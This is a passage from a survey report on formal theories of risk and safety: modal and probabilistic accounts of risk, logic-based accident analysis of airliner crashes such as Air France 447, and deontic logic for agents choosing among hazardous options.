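Ebert and colleagues point out that some established practices seem to rely on this reasoning. Regulators who use a "de minimis" threshold disregard each risk below it without checking whether those risks together exceed it. Courts convict a defendant of theft when the prosecution has proved each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, although the chance that at least one element is false may be much larger than the chance that any particular element is false. Ebert and colleagues accept that these practices may need reform.

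Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, reject checklist reasoning outright. If one person loses a bet when a die lands on 6 and another loses when it lands on 5 or 6, the second is at greater risk, but the two are at equal risk under the modal and normic accounts. They hold that people ignore small risks to save effort, and that this is compatible with small risks adding up.

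Hirvelä and Paterson are surely right when it comes to hazard analysis. If each of 500 components in a plant independently has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a fire this year, the chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Checklist reasoning would put this risk no higher than that from the worst single component, which is one in 1,000. Normal safety led to the same mistake with the 20 patients who received gentamicin.

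### The asbestos wall

Ebert and colleagues' main objection to the modal account concerns factiveness. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so anything true is at maximum risk of being true. Suppose someone is about to drill into the wall of a house built in Western Australia in the 1970s and wonders whether it contains asbestos. The modal risk is at its maximum if it does and lower if it does not, so the person cannot judge the risk to be low without assuming that there is no asbestos. Similarly, a juror could not judge the risk of the defendant being innocent to be low without assuming guilt.

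The treatment agent faces the same difficulty. Whether this patient's kidneys would tolerate gentamicin may already be settled, but the agent knows only that one patient in ten is vulnerable. On the probabilistic account, the risk of kidney damage from the drug is 0.1. On the modal account, giving the drug carries maximal risk if the patient is vulnerable and lower risk if not, so the agent can't tell how high the risk is. The normic account avoids the problem because the actual world need not be among the most normal worlds.

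Pritchard replied in 2022 that the objection rests on a confusion between the actual risk and a reasonable assessment of it based on limited information. Someone with good evidence that the wall is free of asbestos can reasonably judge the risk to be low and still be wrong, as they can about any other objective feature of the world. Pritchard suggests modelling such assessments by ordering worlds according to the person's information about the actual world, rather than according to the facts about it. The account can then guide decisions by directing attention to whatever might bring the harm closer, such as gaps in what a power station's operators know about local weather and earthquakes.

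Smith (2023), in *An objection to the modal account of risk*, argued that the objection still stands:

1. On the modal account, if the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is maximal.
2. Therefore, if the risk is low, the wall contains no asbestos.
3. Anyone who can reasonably judge that the risk is low can therefore also reasonably judge that there is no asbestos.
4. But people need risk judgements precisely when they are not in a position to judge that the harm is absent.

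Smith compares the modal account to advising someone to drill as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos. People who do not know whether their own wall contains asbestos cannot follow this advice, and people who do know have no reason to care about the other walls.

This argument does not depend on anyone having complete information, so Pritchard's distinction between actual and assessed risk does not rebut it. Ordering worlds by information does block the second step, because the actual world may be far from the centre of that order. But the order resembles the plausibility ranking used for belief. If there is no asbestos in any of the central worlds, the person in effect already believes that the wall is free of it, so Smith's objection applies again.

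Smith also questions whether risk is an objective feature of the world. Suppose two people bet on heads and the coin lands heads, but only one of them sees it. That person judges that there is no risk of tails, while the other judges that the risk is high. If only the better-informed person were right, every truth would be at maximum risk and every falsehood at minimum risk. Smith concludes that risk is relative to a body of evidence, so both can be right. On the modal account, the risk of tails is high whatever anyone has seen, because the coin could easily have landed tails.

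### Luck, risk and the unified theory

Another objection is that the modal account of risk does not fit Pritchard's own account of luck. Pritchard earlier defined a lucky event as one that happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of the nearest worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. In *Metaphysics of risk and luck*, Hirvelä (2024) considers a harm that happens in the actual world and in no other. On Pritchard's two accounts, this harm is as unlucky as possible, but the risk of it is also as high as possible because it actually happens. Yet it sounds absurd to say both that the risk of failing is extremely high and that failing would be very unlucky.

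Hirvelä blames the modal account of risk, on which risk depends only on the closest world where the harm occurs. On the account of luck, the number of close worlds where it occurs also matters. Suppose Yen buys 999,999 of the million tickets in a lottery and Triss buys the last one, which wins. On the modal account of risk, Yen was at greater risk of losing than Triss, and buying so many tickets did nothing to reduce that risk.

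The unified theory that Hirvelä and Paterson propose takes both closeness and number into account. Each world v has a similarity s(v) to the actual world, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The risk of p is the share of the total similarity that belongs to worlds where p is true:

R(p) = Σ s(v) over the worlds where p is true ÷ Σ s(v) over all the worlds

In one of their examples, five worlds, the first of which is the actual world, have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. A harm that occurs only in the actual world has a risk of 1/3, so a harm is no longer maximally risky just because it occurs. Hirvelä measures bad luck as 1 − R(p), so this harm's degree of bad luck is 2/3. A harm that occurs only in the second and third worlds does not actually happen, but its risk is higher, at 1.4/3. Small risks also add up. If one harm occurs only in the fourth world and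 another only in the fifth, their risks are 0.5/3 and 0.1/3, and the risk that one or the other occurs is 0.6/3.

If none of the bombs actually explodes, Bomb 1 is riskier than Bomb 2 because its explosion is closer, and riskier than Bomb 3 because it explodes in a larger share of worlds. Whether Bomb 2 is riskier than Bomb 3 depends on exactly how similar the worlds where they explode are to the actual one. If there is one world for each possible draw, Bomb 2 explodes in one of 14 million worlds, and every other world is about equally similar to the actual one, then Bomb 3 is riskier only if the world where Bomb 2 explodes is less than 1/80 as similar as the rest. Hirvelä and Paterson give no procedure for measuring such a ratio.

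R(p) obeys the axioms of probability, but Hirvelä and Paterson argue that the unified theory is not just another probabilistic account, because it also requires closer worlds to receive greater weight. In their theory, worlds differ whenever any proposition is true at one and false at the other. In a program's model, however, the modeller decides how finely to divide the worlds, and this affects the result, as it does if normality means probability. For example, if an uneventful outcome has a similarity of 1 and a harmful outcome 0.5, the risk of harm is 0.5/1.5, or a third. Splitting the uneventful outcome into ten worlds, each with a similarity of 1, reduces the risk to 0.5/10.5, or about 5%.

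Hirvelä and Paterson also consider using normality instead of similarity, but argue against defining normality by the need for explanation. Uncooked spaghetti, for example, nearly always breaks into three or more pieces when bent from both ends. Someone who has broken enough of it knows that the next strand will do the same, but the result still needs an explanation. On the normic account, the risk of this result would therefore be low, even though the person knows it will happen. Other definitions of normality may avoid this problem.

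### Later replies

Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, defends the consequence that the other critics reject. If there is asbestos in the wall, the people in the house are not safe from it, whatever their evidence. Modal risk is the opposite of safety, so the asbestos must also be a risk. In Grossi's example, John has lived for more than a month above buried nuclear waste strong enough to kill anyone living there within a month. He is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation, so it would be odd to say that the risk of waste in the garden is low.

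The example supports the view that people can be at risk from things they know nothing about. It does not answer Smith's point about guidance, because a buyer deciding whether to move in could not use a risk level that depends on whether the waste is there. Grossi accepts a probabilistic notion of risk alongside the modal one and attributes the intuitions about dice and lotteries to the probabilistic notion. Even the unified theory conflicts with those intuitions. If a fair die lands on 1, and the world with that result has a similarity of 1 while the worlds with the other five results have 0.9, the risk of a 1 was 18.2% and the risk of each other number was 16.4%.

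In a talk titled *Varieties of Risk*, like the 2020 paper, Ebert (2026) continued to argue that the modal account is ill-suited to the roles a notion of risk has to play.

### Choosing which worlds are close

A designer who wants □¬h to mean "safe from h" in Williamson's sense has to decide which worlds are close. The philosophical accounts give little guidance on how to measure closeness. *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) notes that Williamson uses "similarity" as a technical term shaped by our grasp of knowledge, so it does not provide an independent test. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* adds that ranking a possible outcome by closeness or normality requires knowledge of many other possibilities, whereas estimating its probability does not.

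The same paper argues that radical change is distant by definition, so the modal account would have to treat any transformative event as low risk, including an existential catastrophe caused by AI. This objection seems to rely on the wrong measure of distance. Bomb 1 would also transform the area around it, but Pritchard calls the explosion close because so little is needed to set it off. A designer should therefore measure how much has to change for a hazard to begin, and ignore how different the world would be afterwards.

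One crude measure of closeness is the number of separate faults needed to cause a disaster. Suppose one plant has a single safety system that fails once in a million demands, and another has two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000. Both plants lose all protection once in a million demands, but this takes one fault at the first and two at the second. The difference matters if an estimate is wrong. If the first plant's system does not work at all, nothing prevents the disaster, but if one of the second plant's systems does not work, the other still fails only once in 1,000 demands. Counting faults can also reveal that the two systems are not independent, for example because a single flood would disable both.

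However, the count depends on how the designer describes the faults, and it can rank hazards badly. Ebert and colleagues imagine a version of Bomb 3 that needs only five balls but is still less likely to explode than Bomb 1. Because fewer balls have to fall in the right way, the explosion is arguably closer, so the less probable disaster would be riskier on the modal account.

Closeness also doesn't show how to weigh risk against severity. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* considers two equally probable and equally severe harms, one of which is more distant and therefore counts as the smaller risk. If the distant harm becomes slightly worse, it can still count as the smaller risk, and an agent that follows this ranking will then accept the worse harm even though both are equally probable. In a 2022 paper, Smith instead used normality only to decide which risks to ignore and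 used probability to weigh the rest. A designer could likewise use closeness to find disasters that need another safeguard, but would still need probabilities and losses to decide whether a third safety system is worth its cost.

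## Unsafe actions and missing knowledge in accident analysis, 1990s to 2018

Accident investigators start with a disaster and work back to its causes. In a 1996 report, Ladkin tried to express this reasoning in tense logic, a modal logic whose worlds are moments in time. Besides "always" and "sometime", the logic needs the operator "since". "P since Q" means Q happened at some past moment and P has been true from then on. For example, a pelican has been in an aircraft's engine since the engine sucked it in.

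Ladkin used this logic to derive a fault tree, which shows the failures that could produce a given accident. The example was a coolant tank with a sensor, a switch and a drain valve, each of which should react within half a second. Ladkin argued that if everything worked, the tank could overflow only if it had also been overflowing about two seconds earlier, and so on back to the start, when it was not overflowing. An overflow therefore meant that either the inflow was abnormal or one of the parts had failed.

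However, order in time does not establish causation. Some researchers had proposed that B causes A when □(B → ◇A) is true, meaning that every B is accompanied by an A at the same time or followed by one later. Ladkin objected that every event would then cause time to pass, because time always passes afterwards. Simultaneous events would also cause each other.

### Why-Because Analysis

In the late 1990s, Ladkin and Karsten Loer built a method called Why-Because Analysis on David Lewis's account of causation. In *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, they count A as a causal factor of B if both happened and B did not happen in the nearest possible worlds where A did not happen. "Nearest" has the same sense as in the modal account of risk, but the investigator looks for the nearest worlds without a suspected cause rather than the nearest world with a harm. Sanders's *Why-Because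 Analysis* adds a test of whether the listed causes are sufficient, meaning that the effect necessarily occurs when all of them are present. The analysis produces a graph with arrows from causes to effects.

The graph can include events that should have happened but did not. In one case, an airliner bound for Frankfurt landed in Brussels. Its crew had addressed the Brussels controller as "Frankfurt" several times, and the controller never questioned it. Ladkin and Loer treat this silence as a state that helps explain the landing.

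In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer examined the crash of a DC-10 at Chicago in 1979. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) stated in its "probable cause" that improper maintenance had damaged the structure holding the left engine, which came off during takeoff. The slats on the front of the left wing, which help it produce lift at low speed, then retracted. The wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled and hit the ground. The damage also disabled the stall warning and the system that would have alerted the pilots that the slats had retracted.

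These causes were not sufficient for the stall. Simulator tests in the NTSB's report showed that pilots could still control the aircraft if they flew faster than the left wing's new stall speed of 159 knots. The pilots slowed to this speed, as the procedure for engine failure prescribed, because they did not know that the slats had retracted. The body of the report explained this, but the statement of probable cause left it out, as did the manufacturer's later account for the public. Including it makes clear why the failed warnings mattered, since the pilots would probably have flown faster if the warnings had worked.

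The counterfactual test can miss causes. If two faults occur together and either alone would have caused the accident, the accident still happens in the nearest worlds where only one of them is absent, so neither fault counts as a cause. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the same problem with two neurons, each of which is enough to excite a third. Ladkin and Loer handle such cases individually.

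Investigators also have to judge which worlds are nearest. In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) noted the claim that the method is objective, meaning that different teams will reach much the same conclusions, and looked for ways to compare their graphs to test this. A formal proof procedure can detect mistakes in a graph, but according to RVS, Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University, most users feel no need for it.

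### Knowledge, belief and safe action

The DC-10 pilots acted unsafely because they lacked a piece of information. The counterfactual test can confirm that their ignorance mattered, but investigators first have to discover it. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018), first presented at a NASA symposium in 2017, introduces Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL), a way to infer such ignorance from the action itself. Its central idea is that a pilot who makes an input believes the aircraft is in a state where that input is safe.

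A DASL model has one accessibility relation for each agent's knowledge, with the operator K, and another for its beliefs, with the operator B. Each action a also has two conditions:

- The **precondition** must be true for a to be possible.
- The **safety precondition**, written s here, must be true for a to be safe.

For instance, a pilot can pull the nose up hard at almost any moment, but this may be safe only while an automatic system prevents a stall. Unlike absolute and normal safety, which depend on an action's outcomes, s is a condition that someone specifies in advance. If they specify it wrongly, no formula in the logic will reveal the mistake.

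Besides the usual [a]φ, DASL has [a,S]φ, which means that φ holds after a if a is safe. ⟨a⟩φ means that a takes place and φ holds afterwards, and ⟨a,S⟩φ adds that a is safe. DASL also represents who notices an action. In Ahrenbach's example, one person reads the name of an Oscar winner from a piece of paper while another watches. Afterwards the reader knows who won, but the watcher does not.

DASL builds the model that results from an action by pairing each world in the old model with each action possible in that world. For an agent, one pair is an alternative to another only if its world is an alternative to the other's world and its action is an alternative to the other's action. Ahrenbach's rule for how actions change other facts is circular, because it defines the facts after an action in terms of themselves, but the argument about pilots does not use this rule.

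| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| T | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true |
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent does not believe both a statement and its opposite |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not |
| EP1 | Kφ → Bφ | The agent believes whatever it knows |
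| EP2 | Bφ → BKφ | If the agent believes something, it believes that it knows it |
| EP3 | Bφ → KBφ | If the agent believes something, it knows that it believes it |
| SP | [a]φ → [a,S]φ | Whatever must follow from an action must also follow from the safe action |
| PR | ⟨a⟩φ → B⟨a,S⟩φ | An agent that acts believes that it is acting safely |

K and B also obey two general rules. The agent knows and believes every theorem of the logic, and if it knows (or believes) both φ and φ → ψ, it also knows (or believes) ψ.

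### From an unsafe action to missing knowledge

Suppose a pilot performs a when its safety precondition is false. The axioms then lead to a conclusion about what the pilot knows:

1. ⟨a⟩⊤: the pilot performs a.
2. ¬s: the safety precondition is false.
3. B⟨a,S⟩⊤: the pilot believes that a is safe (from 1 by PR).
4. Bs: the pilot believes that the safety precondition is true, because a safe action requires it.
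5. ¬Ks: the pilot does not know s, because s is false and only truths can be known (from 2 by T).
6. BKs: the pilot believes that they know s (from 4 by EP2).
7. ¬B¬Ks: the pilot therefore does not believe that they lack this knowledge (from 6 by D).
8. ¬K¬Ks: nor do they know that they lack it (from 7 by EP1).

Lines 5 and 8 together mean that the pilot does not know the safety precondition and does not know that this knowledge is missing. Ahrenbach calls this a failure of negative introspection, the ability to recognise what one does not know. Line 5 depends on s being false, but line 8 holds for every pilot who acts, including one who is right that the action is safe.

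Many logics of knowledge include full negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, as an axiom. DASL cannot, because its agents would then know everything they believed. Suppose Bφ is true. EP2 gives BKφ, D then gives ¬B¬Kφ, and EP1 gives ¬K¬Kφ. Negative introspection would then give Kφ. By T, all of an agent's beliefs would be true, so a pilot who believed an action safe would always be right, and under PR no pilot could act unsafely.

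One could instead keep full negative introspection and drop EP2, so that an agent can believe something without believing that it knows it. This makes sense for a pilot who thinks that the stall protection is probably on but realises that they are not certain. The proof would then stop at line 5, because line 6 depends on EP2. The inference that the pilot was unaware of their own ignorance therefore applies only to beliefs held with full conviction.

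### Air France 447

Ahrenbach's main case is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice had probably blocked a Pitot probe, a tube used to measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, a mode without some of the usual stall protections. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply.

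The model divides continuous instrument readings into a few ranges, such as "cruising" and "very slow". It represents the moment of the nose-up input as follows.

| Item | Configuration in the model | Safety precondition for a hard nose-up input |
|---|---|---|
| Flight mode | Alternate Law 2 | Normal Law |
| Left airspeed reading | very slow | cruising |
| Middle airspeed reading | very slow | cruising |
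| Right airspeed reading | cruising | cruising |

No recording of the right-hand reading exists, so Ahrenbach assumes it stayed correct. Three of the four items differ from the safety precondition, so s is false. Since the pilot made the input, the eight-line argument applies, and it follows that the pilot did not know s and did not know that they lacked this knowledge.

Ahrenbach used Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof, to prove this result and a general theorem that the same conclusion follows for any agent, input and instrument readings whenever the agent acts and the safety precondition is false. Both conclusions follow from the encoded axioms, which include some ordinary rules of logic that Ahrenbach entered without proving them. The proofs do not establish that the pilot satisfied PR.

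Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the pilot's input is a mistaken belief that the aircraft was in Normal Law. But Flight Safety Foundation quotes the French investigators' view that the startle effect and the shock of the autopilot disconnecting could explain how excessive the inputs were. A startled pilot may pull back on the controls without first believing that it is safe.

The model also attributes too many beliefs to the pilot. Since s includes all three airspeed readings, a pilot who believes s must believe that all three show a cruising speed. But the two copilots had noticed and announced that they had lost the speed readings. One of them also mentioned alternate law, although the pilot flying may not have taken this in. An analyst could remove the false conclusion about airspeed by limiting s to the flight mode, but that correction would rely on the cockpit recording.

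### Copa 201 and Asiana 214

Copa Airlines flight 201 left Panama City for Cali in June 1992. Faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is tilted, falsely show a left bank. The captain rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive. A backup indicator was working, and investigators believe the captain meant to switch to it. Because of an outdated training module, the captain used a switch that instead sent the faulty readings to the copilot's display. The crash killed everyone on board.

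In Ahrenbach's model, the left indicator shows a left bank and the middle one, the backup, does not. A hard roll to the right is safe only if the backup also shows a left bank. DASL infers from the captain's input that the captain falsely believed it did, and therefore did not know what information was missing. The attempted switch suggests that the captain may instead have doubted one indicator and thought the new reading came from the other.

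The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) is the official report on Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died. According to the report, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but it made the aircraft start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode where it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three crew members in the cockpit noticed the change.

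Ahrenbach models the autothrottle as off, the pilot's input as a sharp reduction in thrust, and "the autothrottle is on" as the safety precondition. In DASL, it follows that the pilot wrongly believed the autothrottle was on. This agrees well with the NTSB, which listed the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" among the probable causes. But the model has the events in the wrong order. The autothrottle stopped controlling the speed because the pilot reduced the thrust, so a belief that it was on could still have been true when the pilot moved the levers. The inference fits the pilot's next action, pitching the nose down, which is the moment Ahrenbach says the model represents.

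### Two properties for a safer cockpit

Ahrenbach proposes two safety properties that a cockpit could maintain:

- **Safety Negative Introspection (SNI)**, ¬s → K¬Ks: if the safety precondition is false, the pilot knows that they do not know it to be true.
- **Unsafety Delivery (UD)**, ¬s → K¬s: if the safety precondition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.

UD implies SNI. Only truths can be known, so ¬s implies ¬Ks. The agent knows this implication because it is a theorem, so if it knows ¬s, it also knows ¬Ks.

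A model with two worlds, u and v, shows that SNI does not imply UD. Let s be false at u and true at v, and let both worlds be accessible from each under the knowledge relation. At both worlds the pilot considers u possible, so Ks is false at both. K¬Ks is therefore true at u, and SNI holds there. But the pilot at u also considers v possible, where s is true, so K¬s is false at u and UD fails there. If s is the proposition that the stall protection is on, the pilot at u knows that they do not know whether it is on.

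SNI is enough to prevent the unsafe action in DASL. If the pilot knows that they do not know s, then by EP1 they believe that they do not know it. If they acted, PR and EP2 would imply that they also believe that they do know it, and D rules out holding both beliefs. A cockpit display would therefore only have to make the pilot realise that they do not know whether the stall protection is on, not convince them that it is off. This doubt would stop the pilot even if the protection was on, so a display that raised it too often would also prevent safe actions.

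Acting when s is false violates both properties. The conclusion that UD fails, ¬K¬s, is weaker than the failure of negative introspection, ¬K¬Ks, because K¬s implies K¬Ks, although Ahrenbach calls it stronger.

Ahrenbach was building a prototype monitor based on these results. It would compare each input with the aircraft's configuration, infer what the pilot had missed, and dim less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. Dimming is meant to avoid adding another alarm to a cockpit that already has too many. However, pilots may still not gain knowledge from the information presented to them. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot referred to it.

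### Recklessness, slips and logical omniscience

PR rules out recklessness. Suppose a driver sees a red light and crosses anyway to save time. If crossing is safe only when the light is green, PR implies that the driver believes it is green. In DASL, it then follows that the driver does not know it is red, which is false. The same error arises when someone presses the wrong button by accident, or when a pilot knowingly chooses a dangerous manoeuvre because every alternative is worse.

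Why-Because Analysis allows for more kinds of human failure than DASL does. Ladkin and Loer sort them into failures of perception, attention, reasoning, decision, intention and action, and report that each calls for different improvements. A better display may help a pilot who has not perceived the flight mode, but a pilot who panics may need different training. In DASL, every unsafe action implies a false belief, so a monitor based on DASL would always respond by providing information.

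PR also needs two repairs. Under DASL's truth conditions, ⟨a⟩⊤ is true whenever a is possible, even if nobody does it. PR then implies that a pilot who could pull the nose up believes this to be safe, even if they refrain because they know it is dangerous. An analyst can avoid this by including the pilot's decision to act in the precondition. Second, PR applies to every consequence φ. If pulling up will stall the aircraft, PR implies that the pilot believes a safe pull-up will stall it. The eight-line proof needs only the weaker axiom ⟨a⟩⊤ → Bs, which does not imply this.

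The weaker axiom would also repair a gap in Ahrenbach's proof that the axioms hold in the intended models. If an action is possible but is not safe at any world, a model can meet all of Ahrenbach's conditions while PR is false. The weaker axiom has its own simple condition: whenever the agent performs a, s is true at every world compatible with its beliefs.

All standard possible-worlds accounts of knowledge also have the problem of logical omniscience, meaning that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. If ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true at every world where φ is true, so an agent that knows φ also knows ψ. Ahrenbach weakened introspection to make the logic's assumptions about people more realistic, but DASL still assumes logical omniscience.

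As a result, DASL can represent a pilot who lacks a fact but not one who knows the facts and fails to put them together. Suppose a pilot knows that the aircraft is in Alternate Law 2 and that this mode lacks full stall protection. In DASL, the pilot must also know that the aircraft now lacks full stall protection, but a real pilot under stress may not make the connection. The crew of Air France 447 knew that they had lost the speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so telling them again that the readings were lost would not have supplied the missing inference.

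Ahrenbach chose the safety preconditions after investigators had explained the accidents, and this choice largely determines what DASL finds. In the Asiana case, if the safety precondition were "the airspeed is high enough" instead of "the autothrottle is on", DASL would infer a false belief about speed. Both conclusions are plausible, because the NTSB also blamed the crew for not monitoring the airspeed adequately. Researchers could test DASL more fairly by taking the safety preconditions from flight manuals beforehand and applying them to recordings of both ordinary flights and accidents. They could then compare the inferred beliefs with what the pilots said at the time, and count how often DASL attributed ignorance to a pilot who knew the facts.

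## What an agent ought to do when every option carries a hazard, 2001 to 2026

DASL cannot describe a pilot who knowingly chooses a dangerous manoeuvre because every alternative is worse, but deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can. Its standard form uses the obligation operator introduced at the start of the report's models, written here as O. Op is true if p holds at every permitted world, and at least one world must be permitted.

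### Duties that follow a broken duty

The standard definition gives poor guidance after someone has broken a duty, because nobody breaks one at a permitted world. Suppose a hospital has the rule "do not give gentamicin; if you do, monitor the kidneys". Let g mean that the patient receives gentamicin and m that the agent orders extra kidney tests. The first half of the rule is O¬g. The second half has two obvious translations, and neither works:

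- **O(g → m)** follows from O¬g alone. No permitted world contains gentamicin, so "if g then m" is vacuously true at all of them. But O(g → ¬m) follows in the same way, so this translation favours monitoring no more than neglect.
- **g → Om** does create a duty once the patient has received gentamicin. But Om then requires the tests at every permitted world, and at those worlds the patient never received the drug.

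If the hospital also forbids unnecessary tests, O(¬g → ¬m), the second translation leads to a contradiction. O¬g and O(¬g → ¬m) together imply O¬m, while g and g → Om imply Om. No world can both contain the tests and lack them, so no world is permitted. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that.

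One remedy is to rank worlds from better to worse. A conditional obligation O(m/g) is then true if m holds at the best worlds where g holds. In the hospital's ranking, worlds with neither gentamicin nor tests come first, worlds with both come lower, and worlds with gentamicin but no tests come last. O¬g, O(m/g) and O(¬m/¬g) are all true in this ranking. However, Om no longer follows from O(m/g) and g, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing which conditional duty to act on. A natural rule is to condition on everything the agent can no longer change.

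Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, propose a remedy that a computer can run directly. In answer set programming (ASP), a program's solutions serve as possible worlds, and constraints rule some of them out. They turn each obligation into a constraint that rules out the worlds where someone fails to meet it, and they switch that constraint off once a violation has occurred. If the record shows that the patient has received gentamicin, the constraint against the drug no longer applies, the constraint requiring tests takes effect, and every remaining world includes the tests.

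This answer is right for a drug already given, but the method is too lenient for an agent that is still deciding. If the program can choose gentamicin, choosing it switches off the constraint against it. Two kinds of world remain, one with neither gentamicin nor tests and one with both, and the program does not rank the first above the second. Gupta and colleagues find the corresponding pair of worlds in Chisholm's case. An agent that plans with such a program would also need a ranking, which some of the other ASP methods they discuss provide.

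### Forbidden outcomes and forbidden risks

Dynamic deontic logic, which the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer introduced in the 1980s, applies obligation to actions instead of statements. It combines dynamic logic with Anderson's constant V, now read as "a violation has occurred":

- Action a is **forbidden** if [a]V is true, so that every outcome of a is a violation.
- Action a is **permitted** if ⟨a⟩¬V is true, so that at least one outcome is not.
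- Action a is **obligatory** if doing anything else is forbidden.

The hospital's rule no longer causes trouble, because its two halves apply at different worlds. Gentamicin is forbidden at the present world, and monitoring is obligatory at the worlds that result from giving it. But the passage of time does not resolve every such case. Gupta and colleagues repeat an example in which there ought to be no dog, and there ought to be a warning sign if and only if there is a dog. If there is a dog, the broken duty and the duty that replaces it hold at the same time.

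In the treatment example, let V be true wherever the patient has kidney damage or an uncontrolled infection. Waiting always leads to a violation, so it is forbidden. Each antibiotic can lead to an outcome without a violation, so both are permitted. Neither is obligatory by itself, but giving one of them is, because the only alternative is to wait.

This seems sensible for the antibiotics, but the same definition permits Russian roulette, as Lokhorst's definition of safety did. A stricter rule would forbid any action a that *can* lead to a violation (⟨a⟩V). That rule amounts to absolute safety and forbids all three options. These definitions depend only on whether all, some or none of an action's outcomes are violations, so they cannot permit the antibiotics and also forbid roulette. Doing both requires some measure of how good or how likely the outcomes are.

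### Choices, histories and dominance

*Agency and deontic logic* (Horty, 2001) added values to STIT ("sees to it that") logic, which represents time as a tree. Each branch is a history, or complete course of events, and histories that share a past divide at moments. An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into separate sets. By acting, the agent selects one of these sets, but which history in that set occurs depends on other agents and on nature.

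An agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the set it selects. It *deliberately* sees to it that p if p is also false on some other history through the same moment, so p was not inevitable.

The simplest way to define obligation in this framework is to give each history a value and say that whatever is true on all the best histories ought to be. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, a set of course notes, shows why this definition does not describe what an agent ought to do. Albert can coast in a competition, which has a value of 2, or do his best, which leads either to a medal, with a value of 8, or to a good performance without one, with a value of 5. It ought to be that Albert wins a medal, since he does so on the best history. But winning is not in his power, so he ought to do his best.

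The definition can also require an agent to gamble. Suppose the other antibiotic always causes mild nausea, with a loss of 1. The only histories without loss are then those where the patient takes gentamicin and tolerates it. If obligation depended on the best histories alone, the agent ought to give gentamicin even if it damaged nearly everyone's kidneys. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Agency and Deontic Logic* explains, Horty avoids this result by using dominance, an idea from decision theory. He had already proposed this in an article, *Agency and obligation* (1996).

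The definition has three steps. A *state* is one possible combination of the other agents' actions at that moment, counting nature as an agent.

1. Choice K′ dominates choice K if, in each state, every history in K′ is at least as good as every history in K, and the reverse is not true.
2. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it.
3. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p.

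In the treatment example, the states are the four worlds used earlier, which differ in whether the kidneys tolerate gentamicin and whether the infection resists the other antibiotic. With losses of 60 for kidney damage and 100 for an uncontrolled infection, each drug dominates waiting because it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Gentamicin is better than the other antibiotic whenever the infection is resistant, but worse when the infection is not resistant and the kidneys are vulnerable. Neither drug therefore dominates the other, and both are optimal. The agent ought to see to it that the patient receives an antibiotic, but the logic does not determine which one.

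This duty does not permit the agent to give just any antibiotic. If only the other antibiotic were optimal, the agent would still have a duty to give "an antibiotic", because every optimal choice would guarantee that the patient gets one. This is an instance of Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. A program that carries out Horty's duties therefore has to choose from the optimal actions, not from all the actions that fit the wording of a duty.

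The example also treats the state of the kidneys as not yet settled. If it is already settled, every history through the present moment shares it, and the tree contains only the true state. If the kidneys are then vulnerable and the infection is not resistant, the agent ought to give the other antibiotic, but it cannot know this. The modal account of risk had the same difficulty with asbestos. Later versions of STIT add knowledge or belief, so an agent's duties can depend on what it knows or believes.

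### Duties over time

Values can also determine what an agent ought to do after it has broken a duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car behind a slower one. It can stay in its lane, or overtake on the wrong side of the road and risk a head-on collision. Staying is better on every history, so the car ought to stay. If it overtakes anyway, the best histories from then on are those where it returns to its lane within two time steps, so it now ought to return within that time. This second duty doesn't need a separate rule, provided someone assigns values that produce it.

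The same derivation turns everything the optimal choices happen to guarantee into a duty. If staying in lane also limits the motor's energy consumption, the car ought to limit it, even if nobody considered energy when setting the values. An engineer reading a list of derived duties therefore cannot tell which protect people and which are side effects.

A duty may also depend on what the agent will do later. Suppose gentamicin followed by careful monitoring would be the best treatment, but the agent will neglect the monitoring. "Possibilists" hold that it ought to give gentamicin because it could monitor the patient, while "actualists" hold that it ought not to because it won't. In *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his book, Horty analyses this dispute by applying dominance to strategies, which specify an action for each moment, instead of to single choices. For software, the actualists'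 advice seems safer when tests show that the program often skips the monitoring.

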